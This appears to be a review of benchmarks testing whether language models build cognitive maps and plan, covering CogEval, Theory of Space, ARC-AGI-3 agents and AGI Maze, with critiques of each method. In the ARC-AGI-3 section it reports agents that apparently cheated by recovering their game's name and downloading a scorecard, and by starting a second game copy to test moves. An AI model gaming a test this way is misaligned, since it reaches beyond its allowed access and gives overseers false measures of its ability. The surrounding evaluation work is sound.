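In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues gave tests of this kind to eight language models, including GPT-4, using a protocol called CogEval. One prompt describes the six rooms from the revaluation example, and two follow-up prompts change the reward and the doors as in that example. A shortcut prompt adds a door from the lobby to a new room 7, which leads straight to room 6. A detour prompt shuts the usual door to the richest room and adds a longer route through rooms 7 and 8.

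The original experiments on people used pictures or videos. The researchers used six layouts, or graphs. Three were simple lines and trees, and three were "community" graphs, in which places form dense clusters with few links between clusters. The places could represent rooms, people with social ties or related objects. OpenAI's three models answered each prompt 30 times at each of three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are), and the other models answered each prompt once.

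These are some of GPT-4's average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Path of one step | 0.99 |
| Path of two steps | 0.82 |
| Path of three steps | 0.55 |
| Moved reward | 0.67 |
| Changed door | 0.60 |
| Moved reward that calls for a new policy | 0.21 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 |
| Detour | 0.55 |

The caption describes the scores as agreement with a clustering algorithm, wording that is apparently left over from another project. The statistical analysis counts correct answers, which is the sensible way to interpret the scores.

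GPT-4 did worst on the community graphs. When it had to find the shortest path to a place in a neighbouring cluster, it failed all 30 times at temperature 0. A model gives nearly the same answer every time at that setting, so this is closer to one failure than to 30. At higher temperatures, where the answers vary, it succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time, which is better evidence.

The models invented connections that were not in the prompt, took long routes between adjacent places and went in loops, yet they could list the connected pairs of places correctly. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that language models had no "out-of-the-box" planning ability, possibly because they did not understand the cognitive map behind a problem. The results fit the conclusion about planning, but the proposed explanation is less secure, because a model that lists every connection correctly has the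 relations between places and may fail only at chaining them together.

CogEval's scores describe models from 2023 that mostly answered without first working through the problem in writing. On one version of the shortcut test, a prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score from 0.56 to 1.00. Instructions to search the graph systematically did not help consistently. Later models routinely write out long reasoning, so these scores are a poor basis for predicting what they can do.

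### Writing a fair prompt

CogEval is still useful for showing what can go wrong in such tests. Its six-room prompt spells out both complete routes, so after a change the model only has to replace one step in a route already in the prompt. Momennejad and colleagues think the models solved the smaller graphs this way. The prompts for the community graphs listed only single connections. A tester can do the same with any layout by listing the connections in random order and checking that no two consecutive sentences form part of the correct route.

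On a graph with only two choices, guessing is right half the time, so an average score of 0.55 or 0.60 may reflect little knowledge of the layout. All four changes to the six rooms alter which room is the right answer, so these prompts also need the control described earlier, a change too small to affect it.

The wording of a prompt also affects performance. In the six-room prompt, one route has the odd-numbered rooms and the other the even-numbered ones, so a model could choose rooms by their numbers instead of by the doors between them. The researchers found that performance depended on whether the places were rooms, people or objects, and even more on the shape of the graph. One of OpenAI's older models, davinci-003, scored 0.16 on two-step paths and 0.58 on three-step paths. No account of maps predicts a higher score on the longer paths, so something about the particular graphs or prompts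 must have caused it. Using arbitrary names and several wordings of each problem would reduce the risk of such effects.

The test may also have been in the models' training data. To check, Momennejad and colleagues gave GPT-4 a reference to a figure in the original paper and asked it to explain the experiment and draw its layout, which it couldn't do. This check is weak because a model can benefit from text it was trained on without being able to recall a figure. It is also out of date, since the prompts have been public since 2023 and current models may have trained on them. A rerun needs newly generated graphs and names.

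### Exploring before answering

CogEval gave its models the full layout, whereas a rat has to walk through a maze to learn it. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made models explore. Each scene had three connected rooms with four objects in each, and the model knew the objects' names but not their positions. At each step it could go to an object in view, turn, or look at whatever lay within 90 degrees ahead. It chose when to stop, within a limit of 20 steps. The text version described what the model saw in words, such as a chair that was "front-left and near", and the image version showed a picture of the same room.

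The model then answered nine kinds of question, such as the direction and distance from one object to another, or what it would see after a series of moves. To separate exploring from reasoning, the researchers also gave the models a record of exploration by a simple scripted program. These are the average scores in per cent:

| | Text, own exploration | Text, scripted | Images, own exploration | Images, scripted |
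|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 90.4 | 46.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5 | 86.5 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 29.6 | 43.1 |
| People | 86.7 | – | 96.4 | – |

Only three people took part, on five scenes of each kind, so the human figures are rough, but the gap in the image version is too large to doubt. All three models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

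The models explored inefficiently. GPT-5.2 tended to rush to each new door before it had seen all of the current room. A scripted explorer covered the rooms in about nine steps. In the text version, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9 when it read the script's record and 72.0 when it relied on its own longer exploration. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) also separates exploration from memory and reasoning, and finds that the way a model explores has little effect on its answers once it has covered enough ground. The two results are compatible, because GPT-5.2 often stopped before it had covered enough ground.

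### Asking for the map

Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write out a map at every step, giving the coordinates and facing direction of each object seen so far. They scored the final maps on positions, directions between pairs of objects, and facing. The maps scored about 80 per cent in the text version, but in the image version GPT-5.2 scored 32.2 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 52.1 per cent. Some errors came from misreading the pictures, but the models also replaced correct entries with wrong ones at later steps.

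When the researchers supplied the true map, both models answered about 95 per cent of the questions correctly. The models can therefore use a map but have difficulty making one. When they had to write out their own map before answering, their answers became slightly worse. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues mention two earlier tests, VSI-Bench for videos and MindCube for sets of pictures, in which laying out the scene improved a model's answers.

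Zhang and colleagues infer that a model's internal map is better than the one it writes down. But the record of observations stays in the prompt, so the model may instead answer directly from the record, without a map of the whole scene. The quality of the written maps correlated with the quality of the answers, at 0.42 to 0.65, but this could be because difficult scenes make both worse. Researchers could learn more by swapping two objects in the written map and checking whether the answers change to match.

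### Revising the map

After the models explored, the researchers secretly moved or turned four objects and let the models explore again to find the changes. In the text version, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both identified nearly all the changes. In the image version, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0 for moved objects and 14.3 for turned ones, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.5 and 23.9.

An error after a change can come from poor eyesight or from clinging to the old map. To measure the clinging, Zhang and colleagues compared where the object used to be on the model's map (b<sub>old</sub>), where the model puts it now (b<sub>new</sub>) and where it really is (g). Their measure, which they call belief inertia, is

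s = cos θ · exp(−‖b<sub>new</sub> − b<sub>old</sub>‖² / 2σ²)

Here θ is the angle between the direction from g to b<sub>new</sub> and the direction from g to b<sub>old</sub>, and σ is the model's typical error on objects that haven't moved. Suppose a chair has moved from (2, 2) to (6, 2) and σ is 2. If the model now puts it at (4, 2), the error points back to the old place, so cos θ is 1 and s is about 0.61. If the model overshoots to (8, 2), cos θ is −1 and s is almost zero, because the new estimate is far from the old one. When errors point in random directions, s averages about zero.

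GPT-5.2's inertia score for positions, multiplied by 100, was 12.5 in text and 34.7 in images. For facing, inertia was the share of turned objects for which the model kept the old direction, and GPT-5.2's was 5.5 per cent in text and 68.9 per cent in images. The facing result is weaker evidence than it looks that the model clings to old directions, because the models could hardly tell from a picture which way an object faced and so had little reason to give up the old direction.

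The test shows whether a map stays accurate when the world changes, but moving a chair doesn't open or close a route. None of the nine kinds of question asks for a shortcut or a detour, so the scores reveal little about planning.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation added a more open-ended test to its series of reasoning tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games in which the agent gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to find out what its actions do, build a model that predicts their effects, work out what counts as winning, and plan. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs for each level it completes with a human baseline, so a score of 60 per cent doesn't mean that the agent completed 60 per cent of the levels.

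People can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but in March the best AI systems scored under 1 per cent. By May, Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had reached 58.12 per cent on the 25 public games with GPT-5.5. Rodionov instructed Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to write a Python model of each game and, after every revision, to replay all its recorded actions in the model and check that each predicted screen matched the real one. Codex then planned inside the model, and a helper carried out the plan one action at a time, stopping at the first wrong prediction.

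Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, cites this result to argue that agents can solve much of ARC-AGI-3 by writing a compact, executable model outside the network. Potapov does not consider this enough for general intelligence. The argument assumes that the program was responsible for the result, but Rodionov's own follow-up casts doubt on this.

The follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), compared four versions of the agent. The first only had to keep a written description of the game, the second also had to maintain a program, the third also had to simplify its program regularly, and the fourth also had tools for checking the program against past observations. With GPT-5.5 at the higher of two effort settings, they scored 72.51, 69.70, 73.09 and 74.78, respectively. Switching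 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 often made more difference than changing the version of the agent.

With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, the agent with only a written description completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. It scored 95.97, while the agent with the checked program scored 98.77. Requiring the agent to keep a program was therefore not necessary for success. But all four versions could run Python at any time and look back at earlier scripts in the conversation, so the study doesn't show that a model can do without code.

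Rodionov ran each version once per game, and the results varied a lot. In one game, the agent with the checked program scored 4.76, although the same design had scored between 47.62 and 100 on that game with other models and settings.

A more basic problem is that agents can get information by cheating. In an early version of Rodionov's set-up, one agent seems to have recovered the name of its game and downloaded a scorecard or something similar from the web. Another seems to have started a second copy of the game to try moves that wouldn't count. Rodionov threw out those results, hid the names, cut off the internet and blocked second copies. These changes don't remove what a model learned in training, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the 25 games were public, so its near-perfect scores may not carry over to new games.

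### The same model with and without its reasoning

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on games that ARC Prize does not publish, using two setups described in its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves, and compresses it when the conversation grows long. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the other.

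OpenAI had already noticed the effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level on the official setup.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) treats the gap as a reason to discount the higher score. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.) The headline goes too far, because the second setup only lets the model keep its own work and adds no information about the games. The gap does show that a score can't be interpreted without a description of what the agent could remember.

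In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), but it did so only with the special setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports 79 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

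| Date (2026) | Model | Setup | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best systems | Standard | under 1 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Rodionov's, public games | 58.1 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Rodionov's, public games | 96.0 to 98.8 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning kept | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Reasoning kept | 100 |
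| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79 |

ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as compact symbolic world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, quotes an example in which Astra used its own shorthand to record the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of various mechanisms. Marcus was impressed but thinks the key question is how robust the ability is.

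Solving a level does not prove that an agent has a correct model. Rodionov cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some agents noticed an action's local effect but never worked out the general rule, and some completed an early level without learning anything that helped on later ones.

### A maze the agent can't see

Many games like those in ARC-AGI-3 show the player everything on the screen, as Potapov notes, so an agent doesn't have to remember what is out of sight. Potapov's AGI Maze is closer to the problem a rat faces in a maze. The agent knows only its starting square and the size of the grid. After each move up, down, left or right, it reads a line of text describing the result, for example that a wall blocked its way. It has to find a key, then a treasure chest, then the exit. Some mazes have rivers that carry the agent in an unknown direction,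 or pits that drop it somewhere else, so it can lose track of its position.

Potapov mostly tested small, cheap models, without a notepad. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, within twice the number of steps that Potapov considers reasonable for a person:

| Maze | Random moves | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Light | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 24.3 | 11 | 65 | 79 | 28 |
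| 4 by 4 | 9.2 | 4 | 8 | 39 | 17 |
| 3 by 3 with rivers | 22.3 | 2 | 53 | 51 | 8 |
| 5 by 4 with rivers and pits | 3.2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The column for random moves is the most useful part of the design. Without it, MiniMax's 28 per cent on the smallest maze would look like modest skill, but random moves score about the same.

On the hardest of these mazes, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40 per cent. Potapov then made the agent write down, before each move, what it had explored and what it planned to do. GPT-5.5 rose to 60 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 70, while the small models scored zero. Potapov concludes that the networks don't construct this information internally from the plain history, even though it follows from that history.

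That may be right, but the evidence is limited. Potapov made only "a few runs" with the stronger models. If there were ten of each, a rise from three successes to six would happen by chance almost one time in five, although both models improved by the same amount. Writing a note also gives the model more computation before each move, whatever the note contains. A control agent could write notes of the same length that the software deletes after each move. If it does as well as the agent that keeps its notes, the benefit comes from the extra computation, not the stored record.

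### Where the map is

A cognitive map is internal by definition, so a tester has to decide what counts as part of the agent. If the agent is the network together with its files, a map in a file is internal, and an agent that uses it to find a route it has never taken has passed Tolman's test. If the claim is about the network alone, the file is evidence only that the network can draw and read maps. People also do better with tools. In the text version of Zhang's test, their score rose from 86.7 to 99.0 when they used instruments such as protractors and compasses.

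Finding a map in a network's activations supports the strongest claim about the network. Researchers can test for one with the probes and edits used on the maze and taxi networks, but these methods require access to the activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. Outside testers of a closed model can only study its behaviour and whatever it writes.

Written reasoning is easier to read but may not be what determines the move. To check, a tester can change one statement in it, for example that the door from room 3 leads to room 6, and let the model continue. If the next moves fit the altered door, the model is using that statement. If they fit the real one, it is getting the layout from somewhere else, probably the earlier observations in its prompt. On ARC-AGI-3, the reasoning that the better setup preserves is opaque, so outsiders can't edit it this way. They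 can only remove all of it, roughly as the standard setup does. The drop from 99.9 to 62.7 per cent shows that something in the reasoning matters, but it could be a map, a plan or a list of failed attempts.

A tester can make the same edit to an agent's notes. The tester can also delete the agent's conversation history, keep only its notes, and give it a new goal in a place it has visited. A good map in the notes will get the agent there, but a note such as "go left, then up to the exit" will not. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent suited to this test. It keeps confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain after its conversation ends. It scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics card. The network was not trained on the test games, so anything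 the agent learned about a game had to be in its files or its current conversation.

Code is the easiest kind of map to examine, because the tester can run it from any position and compare every prediction with the real environment. Rodionov's checks covered only moves the agent had already made, so a program that just listed past moves would pass them. Moves the agent hasn't tried are more informative. They work well for testing rules, such as which way a river flows along its whole length, but no program can predict a wall the agent has never touched. A better test of a layout is a new route made up of passages the agent has already used.

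An agent can also have a correct program and not use it. In Rodionov's follow-up, nothing forced the agent to consult its model before it acted. A tester could check whether it does by changing one rule in the file between moves and seeing whether the agent's next plan contains the corresponding mistake. Later plans are weaker evidence because the agent may notice the error and repair the file.
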